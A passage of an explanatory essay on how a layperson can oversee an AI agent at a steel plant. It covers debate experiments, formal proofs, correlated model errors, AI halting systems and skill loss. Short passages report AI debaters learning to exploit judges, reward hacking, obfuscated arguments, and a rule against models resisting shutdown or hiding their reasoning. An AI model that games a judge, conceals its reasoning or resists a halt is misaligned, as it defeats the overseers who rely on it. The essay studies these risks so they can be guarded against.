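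*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked the genuine quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. AI judges reached 76%, up from 48%. Optimising the debaters for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate, whereas Wen and colleagues' models, which had no opponent, misled people more often as they became more persuasive.

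In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested nine kinds of task, including mathematics and science questions, using only AI judges. Debate beat consultancy. It also beat having the judge answer alone on tasks where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but on the other tasks that comparison gave mixed results. The mixed results are the ones that apply to the manager, because she could read every furnace record in the plant but lacks the knowledge to interpret them.

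Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied a situation closer to hers. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued in three turns of at most 100 words each. The judges had no expertise in the subject, and about half started with a mistaken general belief about it.

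| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, after a debate | 41% | 58% |
| One person, after hearing a single AI adviser | 51% | 49% |
| One person, after a debate on a related question | 51% | 58% |
| A group of people, by weighted vote after a debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate helped people in the 2026 study, but a lone adviser didn't. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a lone adviser had helped, though less than debate did. The judges in the 2026 study chose between two statements, so guessing would have been right half the time, and a judge who is right 58% of the time shouldn't approve a furnace cycle. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the difference was far from statistically significant (*p* = 1.0).

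People did better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where 70.1% of their judgements after a debate were correct. The claims were about COVID-19, which everyone had already heard a good deal about, so people may have had more background knowledge to draw on.

Studies have not settled how AI judges compare with people. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were more accurate than the real ones, at 78.5%. In the 2026 study, debate made one AI judge better and another apparently worse. Training on debates has also had mixed results. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which it reduced reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the score should measure), and another in which the debaters improved at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

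Debate may also work less well as the gap in ability between judge and debater grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four ways for a weaker AI to oversee a stronger one. At a fixed gap in ability, debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger AI improved.

A debate supplies counterarguments, so the manager doesn't have to think of them herself, but she still has to ask the right question. If she asks which cycle causes less warping, two honest debaters may never mention toughness. And if both debaters are copies of one model that doesn't know how this alloy behaves, neither will bring up that behavior. She can make the judging easier by requiring the debaters to base each claim on a record she can look up, such as a steel supplier's certificate. Such records would help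 her in the same way that verified quotations helped Khan's judges.

A panel might judge better than one person, depending on who is on it. When the judges on a panel were alike, those in the minority changed their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. On diverse panels, the reverse was true. The plant should therefore put the manager on a panel with, for example, a design engineer and a furnace technician, and have them vote before they talk.

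### Dividing the work into parts a layperson can check

A claim that is too difficult to judge as a whole may have parts that are easy to judge. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu and colleagues at OpenAI split up the task of summarising a novel. A model summarised short passages, then summarised those summaries, until it had covered the whole book. People could assess each step without reading the whole book. About 5% of the final summaries were as good as human-written ones, but many read like lists of events. Even if a summary describes each passage accurately, it can miss what the book is about.

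Suppose the agent at the plant proposes a housing that keeps the original 20 mm wall and saves weight with lighter flanges. It claims the housing will survive 66,000 starts. The manager asks it to list everything the claim depends on.

| Part of the claim | Can the manager check it? |
|---|---|
| Customers start their pumps at most six times a day for 30 years | Yes, by asking them |
| The wall is at least 20 mm thick everywhere | Yes, a technician can measure it |
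| The stress in the wall is 100 MPa | She can repeat the arithmetic, but not judge whether the formula suits this shape |
| Cast steel survives 66,000 cycles at that stress | She can find the published figure, but not judge whether it applies to this foundry's castings |
| Nothing else shortens the housing's life | No |

The division is useful even though she can't finish the job, because it leaves the metallurgist and the engineer two fewer items to check and shows them exactly which assumptions need their attention. The last item is the most dangerous one to leave out, because a lighter flange may crack when a misaligned pipe pulls on it, and the list would look just as complete without it.

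Small risks also add up. If each of 20 parts has an independent 1% chance of containing an error that the supervisor misses, there is an 18% chance that the conclusion depends on at least one missed error. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a related problem in debates, called obfuscated arguments. A debater can build a long argument from plausible steps, and an honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the faulty step. Theorists have proposed rules to limit this problem.

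Working through such lists may gradually teach the manager some engineering. The blogger yondonfu argues in *Supervising unreliable experts* that peer reviews and similar methods have this side effect in any organisation, because the supervisor hears what questions good experts ask. The essay offers no data, but the idea is plausible, and it is a reason for her to sit in when the engineer reviews the list.

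### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, when a task is divided into parts, a computer can also check that the parts add up to the whole. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. It rejects any proof with a gap, regardless of who wrote it or how long it is.

Anthropic used Lean for its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher, Tianyi Peng. The proof has 13 million lines and depends on 29,500 intermediate theorems, which is too much for anyone to review by reading. When Andrew Wiles presented the original proof in 1993, several mathematicians spent two months on it before a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took Wiles more than a year to repair.

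With Lean, people only have to check the statement the agents proved, not the proof itself. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* above 2. But Anthropic didn't rely on reading that line. A separate program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Without these checks, people might not have noticed if the agents had proved something that looked like Fermat's theorem but relied on a different definition.

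Besides commenting on priorities, Peng had worked with colleagues at Columbia University to design the platform that rescued the project after the agents' early attempts failed. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without that platform or any steering. Researchers still had to specify the work beforehand, supplying 60 statements to prove, the definitions behind them, 47 results from the earlier proof and a one-sentence sketch of the route.

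Software rarely has a one-line statement to prove that everyone agrees on. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Theorem took their statements from existing tests. Engineers had already written "fuzz tests" for 123 open-source libraries. These tests feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude proved that 239 of the test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes, not only the inputs a test tries.

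The work took a few weeks, and Claude patched some bugs along the way. For comparison, experts needed years to verify seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines. But the guarantee applies to those test programs on a modelled computer, and doesn't show that the libraries have no other bugs (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). For example, a library that reads photographs could turn every photograph upside down and still be proven never to crash.

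### Whether the right statement was proved

When the statement is longer, experts have to check it. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and a formal description of the processor that people have to trust. Reviewers can therefore skip more than 99% of the text, but they need to understand cryptography and machine code to check the rest. A person also guided the agent that wrote the specifications.

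In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give an example of a formal statement that doesn't match the claim it is supposed to express. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of service, but anyone can check the example. Researchers asked an AI to translate into Lean the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The AI declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false step became provable.

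It isn't rare for a formal description to pass automated checks and still describe the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an agent wrote graduate-level mathematical statements that the proof checker Lean accepted 89.5% of the time, but that meant the right thing only 60.5% of the time. Another AI had to describe how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent. It produced essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.

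A non-expert can catch some of these errors. She can ask for one realistic case that satisfies all the conditions, which would have exposed the impossible *x*. She can also have somebody break the program on purpose and check whether the proof still succeeds. She should ask which property the proof establishes, since "verified" alone means little. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, recommends always saying "formally verifying X properties of Y". He also notes that a bug report is easier to trust than a proof, because the reader can watch the bug happen.

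### Simulation and prototypes

Engineers use simulation to predict how a steel housing will behave, because a proof assistant cannot establish this. A typical program divides the housing into thousands of small elements, takes the loads and the properties of the steel as inputs, and calculates the stress in each element. Engineers then check whether the program solved its equations accurately (verification) and whether the equations and inputs describe the real housing (validation).

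The manager can help verify the simulation by having the agent rerun it with elements half the size. If the highest stress changes a lot, the first result wasn't reliable.

A check like this might have saved the Sleipner A gas platform, whose concrete base sank in a Norwegian fjord during a test in August 1991. The research institute SINTEF investigated and found that the designers' computer model had divided part of the structure too crudely. As a result, the model underestimated the shear stress there by 47%, and the walls were made too thin. A more careful simulation after the accident predicted failure at a depth of 62 metres, close to the actual 65 metres.

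Validation requires measurements on a real housing. A design engineer who didn't build the simulation should choose the loads and decide where to attach strain gauges, which measure how much the metal stretches. The agent should record its predictions before the test, so that it can't adjust the model afterwards to fit the results. Suppose it predicts a stress of 100 MPa in the wall and 130 MPa at the flange, and the gauges indicate 102 and 170. The manager can see that something is wrong at the flange, but she needs the engineer to find out what.

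Validating the stresses the simulation calculates doesn't validate the steel's toughness, which the simulation takes as an input. If the agent enters the handbook value, the program will report that a housing made brittle by slow cooling is safe. The metallurgist has to confirm that value by testing steel from the plant's own furnace.

Testing a prototype avoids many of these assumptions. A test rig that pressurises a housing every ten seconds gets through 66,000 starts in less than eight days. Somebody still has to decide how far past 66,000 to run the test, since castings vary and one housing could survive by luck. The test also doesn't reproduce thirty years of corrosion. But the manager knows how production works, so she can insist that the prototypes come from an ordinary night shift and not from a batch that the foundry poured with special care.

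### When a second AI makes the same mistakes

Critic models and AI debate often use one AI to check another. A plant does the same when it has one agent design a housing and a second simulate it. If both agents learned the same wrong toughness value for the material, the simulation will confirm the design despite the error.

Models' errors are likely to overlap because developers train them on much of the same text and in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. So buying the two best models on the market may provide less of a second opinion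 than it appears to.

Looking inside models doesn't make their errors independent either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* compared models' written answers with "probes", which estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. Two models wrongly agreed on 13.3% of false claims in their written answers, and on 9.1% when probes were used. The rate fell because the probes were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers (0.28 against 0.25).

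A plant can measure the overlap for its own work:

1. The metallurgist collects 100 furnace cycles with known faults and mixes them with sound ones.
2. Two AIs review all of them without seeing each other's answers.
3. Somebody counts the faults that each AI missed and the faults that both missed.

Suppose the first AI misses 20 faults and the second misses 15. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%, or three faults. At worst they would both miss 15, because the overlap can't exceed the misses of the better AI. Suppose the count is 11. With *a* and *b* as the two miss rates and *j* as the share that both miss, the correlation is

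*ρ* = (*j* − *ab*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

which here is 0.08/0.143, or about 0.56. Adding the second AI has cut the missed faults from 20 to 11, when the plant might have expected three.

The count suits questions with a yes-or-no answer. When two AIs have to supply a number, it also matters whether they make the same mistake. If the correct tempering temperature is 650 °C and the AIs propose 600 and 700, both are wrong, but the disagreement will alert the manager. For this reason, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong.

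The plant should choose the second AI that, paired with the first, lets the fewest faults past both, even if another is more accurate by itself. A third model might miss 25 of the 100 faults, but if the first AI also misses only six of those, it would be a better partner than the model that misses 15, 11 of which the first AI also misses. With only 100 faults, the difference between six and 11 could be due to chance, so the metallurgist should test the models on more faults before the plant relies on it.

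The supervisor can only plant faults she knows about, and she learned her trade from some of the same textbooks the AIs trained on. To catch faults that neither she nor the AIs know about, the factory depends on physical tests, such as breaking steel samples and running prototypes until they fail.

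## Stopping the system, taking over, and keeping the skill to do so

Breaking steel samples and bursting prototypes catches faults in the housings, but it doesn't help when the agent goes wrong at two in the morning with a furnace full of steel. Somebody then has to take over, which involves three separate acts:

- **Stopping** prevents the agent from doing anything more.
- **Making safe** brings the process to a state in which people can leave it alone without harm.
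- **Restoring** means finishing the work, or starting it again, without the agent.

Almost anyone can stop an agent if the plant has a stop button. Restoring the work can take as much skill as doing it from scratch. Making the plant safe takes more skill than stopping the agent but less than restoring the work, and it takes less expertise in an emergency the more of the procedure experts have prepared in advance.

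### Why stopping can be dangerous

A stop button that turns everything off could be more dangerous than leaving the agent running. Suppose the pump-housing plant hardens its steel in a furnace filled with a protective gas that contains hydrogen and carbon monoxide. While the furnace is very hot, any air that leaks in burns off at once. If somebody cuts the power, the furnace cools, and the gas contracts and draws air in. Below about 760 °C, the mixture of gas and air can build up without burning and then explode.

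A safe button would cut off the agent's access to the controls and leave a simple thermostat holding the temperature. If the heating failed as well, a spring-loaded valve would open and flood the furnace with nitrogen, which doesn't burn. Engineers have to design and test this in advance, but the operations manager can then press the button without knowing how it works.

Stopping a chemical reactor can be just as dangerous. In July 1976, workers at a plant near Seveso in Italy interrupted an unfinished batch for the weekend and turned off the heating and the stirrer. The upper wall of the reactor was still hot enough to start a reaction in the unstirred liquid. Several hours later the reaction ran out of control, and a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic chemical, spread over the neighbouring towns.

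Once a safe state exists, a layperson can reasonably stop the agent on a vague suspicion. If a needless stop ruins one load worth $8,000 and an explosion would cost $2 million, stopping is worth it whenever the chance of an explosion is above 0.4%, even if the manager doesn't know what is wrong. But this calculation assumes that stopping is itself safe, and she needs the engineers to check that.

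| Act | Example at the plant | Expertise needed at the time | What experts prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Press the button | Almost none | A cut-off that works without the agent's cooperation |
| Making safe | Hold the temperature or flood the furnace with nitrogen | Little if it is automatic, a furnace technician's if not | The safe state, the valves and written steps |
| Restoring | Finish the cycle by hand and decide whether the steel is still good | A technician's and a metallurgist's | Standard recipes, a recent schedule and regular practice |

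### Three Mile Island

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, stopping the reactor was easier than keeping it cool afterwards. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators failed, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. But the fuel in a stopped reactor keeps producing heat, about 6% of full power at first and still around 1% an hour later. In a reactor of that size, 1% is almost 30 megawatts, so the operators had to keep the fuel covered with water.

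During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. *The Need for Change*, the presidential commission's report on the accident that year, describes how the operators thought the valve was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out. The light going out meant only that the valve had received the signal to close.

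The cooling system was losing water, but the operators also thought it held too much. The control room had no gauge for the water around the fuel, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. Steam forming elsewhere was pushing that level up, and their training had taught them never to let the tank fill, so within about five minutes they cut back the emergency pumps that had started automatically. The pipe behind the valve was unusually hot, but the operators were used to high readings there because of an earlier leak.

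The valve stayed open for more than two hours, until a shift supervisor who had just arrived suspected a leak and had a backup valve closed. About half of the core melted, although little radiation escaped.

The men on duty were licensed operators with experience in the US Navy's nuclear programme, so they had far more than working knowledge. They knew how to run the plant and respond to the emergencies they had practised, but this one didn't look like any of those.

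Other people did understand it. In 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes, with the reactor at low power. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, then urged his company to warn operators about the mistake, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

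### An engineer on every shift

After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required every plant to have a shift technical advisor, someone with a degree in engineering or science, or the equivalent, and special training in how the plant behaves in accidents. The advisor didn't run the controls, so that someone with no other duties could check whether the crew's explanation fitted all the readings.

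The NRC could instead have required every operator to have an engineering degree, but that would have taken years. It described the advisor as a temporary measure that plants might be able to drop once they had better-qualified supervisors and better control rooms.

An expert on call can help only if the operators call early enough for the expert to arrive in time. At first, advisors could be anywhere on the site within ten minutes of the control room. When Davis-Besse lost its feedwater supply in June 1985, the operators had nearly stabilised the plant by the time the advisor arrived. Operators also have to realise that they need help, but those at Three Mile Island thought they understood what was happening.

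Later that year the NRC let plants combine the advisor's role with that of a senior operator, and said it preferred this arrangement. An advisor who is also a senior operator is in the room, knows the plant and has the crew's respect, but she is also busier and more likely to share any mistaken explanation the crew has of a problem. In 2021 the NRC approved a staffing plan without a shift technical advisor from NuScale, a company that designs small reactors. NuScale's reactors can cool themselves after a shutdown without power or operator action, so the plan relies on the expertise of the engineers who designed them rather than on an advisor on shift.

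American plants have had no comparable accident since 1979, but it is hard to tell how much the advisors helped, because the industry also introduced better simulators, displays and emergency procedures. The older procedures required operators to identify the fault and then follow the steps for it. The newer ones start from readings, such as how far the cooling water is below its boiling point. If that margin is too small, operators keep adding water whatever they think the cause is.

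Copying this would cost the pump-housing plant less than employing a metallurgist on every shift. If the furnace's two temperature sensors gave different readings, the night crew would stop the agent, hold the temperature with the backup thermostat, load no more steel and phone for help. They wouldn't need to work out which sensor was wrong. How quickly the expert has to respond depends on how long the process can wait. A metallurgist who lives an hour away could arrive in time to decide what to do with a load of steel, but not to prevent a gas explosion that could happen in ten minutes.

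### Stopping an AI agent

AI companies have recently put a lot of work into ways to stop their systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains how it works in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Other AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of the models in these jobs, and can raise an alarm or pause a job. Control Room marks the job as stopped, and the computers reject its next request to run the model. The delay comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

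Control Room also fails closed, meaning that if it breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the computers reject every request until it works again. That is sensible for research, where an interrupted job mostly wastes time and money. But if an agent were the only thing controlling a furnace, a fault in the halting system would leave the furnace without a controller. A plant would need a backup controller before it could safely copy this design.

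A furnace that heats up by 5 °C a minute gains only about 3 °C in 35 seconds, so stopping it faster would hardly matter. Speed matters more with an agent that is breaking into computers, because it can do a lot of damage in that time. The 35 seconds begin when a person or a monitoring system decides to intervene, so they don't include the time taken to notice the problem, which was more than two hours at Three Mile Island.

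A halt also shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that bars its models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The company intends the code to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). A model trained this way should be easier to stop, but the code doesn't guarantee how a model will behave. OpenAI's approach is safer in this respect because the computers won't run the model, whatever it tries to do.

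Neither company's measure covers what to do after an agent stops. A halted agent may have left a schedule half changed or a robot holding a casting, and some of its commands may still be running on other machines. Plants and software teams have to plan for these situations themselves.

### Endoscopists after AI

Restoring the work requires people who can still do it, and Bainbridge warned that operators who only watch will lose the skill. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

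Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

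This was an observational study, so something else may have changed at the same time. The doctors were busier, with the number of colonoscopies in the study rising from 795 to 1,382, including 734 done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors would find less even if their skill were unchanged.

The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, a smaller share than they had found without AI a few months earlier. Either the doctors lost so much skill that the AI made up for only part of it, or the workload or the mix of patients lowered detection in both groups. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose much skill. The study is a good reason to measure skill loss in other jobs, but it doesn't establish how large the loss is.

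### Learning to code with AI

The endoscopists already had the skill, but a beginner who works with AI may never acquire it. Experiments can test this more easily because researchers can assign people to groups at random.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, and half of them could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 4 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% gap. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

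The AI group fell furthest behind the group without AI on questions about finding errors, the skill a person most needs when taking over from a failed agent. This is probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group scored lower on average at every level of coding experience.

Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. The seven people who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, while the four who had the AI write everything averaged 39%. The four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24% and were the slowest. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been more interested or more able already. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that only the overall difference between the groups shows cause and effect.

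The software engineer Sean Goedecke objects in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that about half of the AI group spent most of their time retyping the AI's code by hand. Without them, the AI group was 25% faster. He also points out that the assistant ran on GPT-4o, already an old model at the time. He accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but argues that they may do more tasks. If each task teaches them 75% as much, they need to do a third more tasks to learn the same amount.

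This could work for a developer who sees a lot of varied code. It seems less likely to work for the furnace, because a technician can watch the agent run a thousand normal cycles without learning how to handle an abnormal one. A better model could make the problem worse, since people would encounter even fewer errors.

### Maintaining a program without the AI

Another experiment comes closer to a real takeover. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) gave 78 novice programmers 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing courses. One group worked without AI and another used it freely. A third group had to pass an "explanation gate" before adding the AI's code to their program. They had to explain in their own words why the code worked, and a second AI rejected explanations that only described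 it. They needed 2.4 attempts on average.

Then Sankaranarayanan turned off the AI and put a fault into each program. A course would appear to have been added but vanish when the page reloaded, because the program no longer waited for the database to confirm. Participants had 30 minutes to fix it by hand.

| Group | Average score of the finished program | Average building time | Fixed the fault without AI |
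|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65% | 88 minutes | 18 of 26 |
| Unrestricted AI | 92% | 48 minutes | 6 of 26 |
| AI with explanation gate | 89% | 65 minutes | 16 of 26 |

Of the people who had used AI freely, 77% failed, compared with 39% of those who had to explain the code. The two groups' programs had been about equally good, so anyone judging people by their programs would have missed the difference.

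The size of the gap is uncertain. With 26 people in each group, the 95% range for the difference is roughly 14 to 63 percentage points. The gate also included a question about how the code "handles state updates", and the fault was in that part of the program. Of the people in the gated group who fixed it, 64% said they knew where to look only because of the gate. The gate might have helped much less with a fault its questions didn't cover.

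The gated group also spent about 16 minutes longer building the program, and Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that slowing people down may have helped by itself. Participants took the test right after they finished building, so it doesn't show whether their understanding lasted. All the participants were new to this kind of programming, so an expert might gain nothing from the gate.

### When AI helps people learn

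AI doesn't always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while studying did better on a later test. A study session without AI raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and access to AI increased that gain by about a quarter. A smaller gain remained a week later. Some students broke the test's rules, but the benefit of AI was still between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations when the researchers excluded various groups of them.

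*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the gains in that experiment went mainly to students who asked the AI to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. The paper also describes trials with 1,222 people in which AI improved their work while they used it but left them performing worse without it afterwards, especially if they had asked for solutions rather than hints. The students and the developers therefore seem to differ less than the headline results suggest. In both groups, people who used AI to understand the work learned, but they were not randomly assigned to use it that way.

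People's results with AI are a poor guide to what they can do without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, but the study also found that people's performance with AI overstated what they could do alone. A plant therefore can't tell from smooth production under AI whether its staff could take over.

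### Keeping the skill alive

The obvious way to keep the skill is to do some of the work by hand. At the plant, furnace technicians could run one load a week without the agent, using a standard recipe and housings the plant can afford to scrap.

Evidence from airline pilots suggests that mental skills need practice more than manual control does. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand quite well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks. With only 16 pilots and no comparison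 over time, the study can't show that automation caused the problems. But it suggests that a technician who turns the burners by hand while the agent tells her what temperature to aim for isn't getting the practice she most needs, which is in deciding the temperature herself.

Frequent manual practice alone may not be enough to preserve skill. After the Polish centres introduced AI, their doctors still did almost half of the examinations in the study without it, but their detection rate in those examinations fell. The drop may not have been a real loss of skill.

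Simulator drills let people practise faults that rarely happen in a real furnace or would be too dangerous to create there. The drills work less well if trainees know which fault is coming. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies such as stalls and engine failures. The pilots responded well when an emergency happened the way it did in training, but much less consistently when it came as a surprise.

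Varying the drills seems to help. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) trained 20 pilots in a simulator. The half who trained with unpredictable and varied scenarios later handled a new, surprising failure better than the rest. The experiment was small and tested the pilots soon after training, so it doesn't show how often a plant should repeat its drills. But the plant could easily vary which sensor fails, at what point in the cycle, and whether the agent reports it. The operations manager should take part too. Even though she never learned metallurgy, she can practise pressing the button, checking that the furnace has gone into its safe state, and reaching the right person by phone at night.

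Mitchell and colleagues recommend that supervisors write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's, to stay alert. Doing so also gives them practice during ordinary work, but the evidence suggests that they need an explanation afterwards to learn from it. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) tested this with 221 people who answered questions about nutrition. Those who got minimal feedback on their answers had an average learning score of 0.14, compared with 0.32 for those who got an explanation. A repeat with 270 people supported the result.

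People who had to reach their own conclusion from the AI's explanation, without seeing its recommendation, learned about as much (0.34). They also made better decisions at the time, because they had the information before they answered. For a real furnace load, the agent could show the metallurgist the alloy, the wall thickness and the sensor readings, and hide its recommended temperature until she has chosen one. These were short experiments with people learning simple facts, so they are only indirect evidence that the method preserves an expert's skill over years.

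The plant can check whether she is keeping her skill by saving the temperatures and hardness values she predicts. Once a month, somebody could compare them with the later furnace readings and test results. If her errors grow, she needs more practice without the agent, and the plant will know this before it has to rely on her.

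## Deciding whom to appoint and what they must know

The pump-housing plant can maintain a metallurgist's skills only if it has a metallurgist. It has to decide which experts to employ, which to keep on call, and which decisions the operations manager can make alone. Nuclear power companies face a similar problem when they buy technical work from contractors, and the British regulator has written detailed guidance on it.

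### The intelligent customer

A company with a licence to run a British nuclear site can buy almost any kind of technical work, but it can't pass on its responsibility for safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) therefore expects it to be an intelligent customer. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines this as the ability to do five things:

1. Recognise where and when work is needed.
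2. Specify the work.
3. Choose suitable standards for it.
4. Supervise and control it.
5. Review the result and accept or reject it.

When a contractor writes part of a safety case (the documented argument that a plant is safe), ONR says the company that hired it must judge whether the contractor is qualified, uses a suitable method, and starts from the right data and assumptions. The company must also understand the limits of the analysis, challenge it, and be able to lead the presentation of the argument to the regulator. It doesn't need to be able to do the detailed analysis itself.

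Supervising the agent takes more than working knowledge. The plant's metallurgist has to know whether the toughness value in the agent's furnace simulation is right for the alloy, which the operations manager couldn't judge. She doesn't have to be able to write the simulation herself.

ONR treats the intelligent customer as a function of the whole company, so no single person has to know everything. Several people share the role, each formally appointed for particular work, and the board of directors is ultimately responsible for it.

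Inspectors test the capability by asking the company how it knew that it needed outside help, where the specification came from, and how it decided that the result was good enough. The operations manager could answer all three questions about a furnace schedule, but only the last one about slow cooling, by pointing to the warping figures and the hardness reading.

### What has to stay in the company

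"Core safety capability" is ONR's term for the knowledge, experience and people that a company needs to control safety at all times. ONR regards direct employment as generally the most secure way to keep this capability, but it also accepts people on loan from a parent company and "embedded" contractors, who have the same training and follow the same procedures as the company's own staff. A metallurgist who works at the plant every Tuesday under a long contract could therefore count, unlike a consultancy that sends whoever is free.

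This capability includes the design authority, the people responsible for keeping the design safe for as long as the site exists. According to ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025), they must be independent of operations, report to the board, and be able to reject a design change. They can also recommend that operations stop.

ONR's list of what a design authority must know starts with why the design is the way it is. When the agent made the housing wall thinner, nobody at the plant knew why the wall had been designed that way. The list also includes the assumptions behind the design, such as how people will operate the equipment.

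Independence matters even if the operations manager learns enough engineering to judge a thinner wall. She is responsible for late orders, so she has a reason to approve a change that speeds up production. The power to reject changes also matters, as the Coast Guard learned from its Deepwater programme, where its engineers could only advise.

A company can leave detailed knowledge of some equipment to a "responsible designer", often the firm that designed it. ONR doesn't count that firm as part of the core capability, and it expects the company to plan for the firm ceasing to exist.

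ONR names four cases in which decisions about contractors contributed directly to problems: the nuclear construction projects at Olkiluoto in Finland and Flamanville in France, the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England, and the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig.

The Buncefield accident, which injured more than 40 people, is the clearest example of missing knowledge. Petrol overflowed from a tank because a gauge had stuck and the emergency switch that should have stopped the filling didn't work. The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The people who installed and operated the switch didn't understand what the padlock was for and left it off.

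These four bad cases show that a company can get into trouble for not knowing something as small as the purpose of a padlock. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because nobody compiles a list of contracts that went well despite an ignorant customer.

### How an agent differs from a contractor

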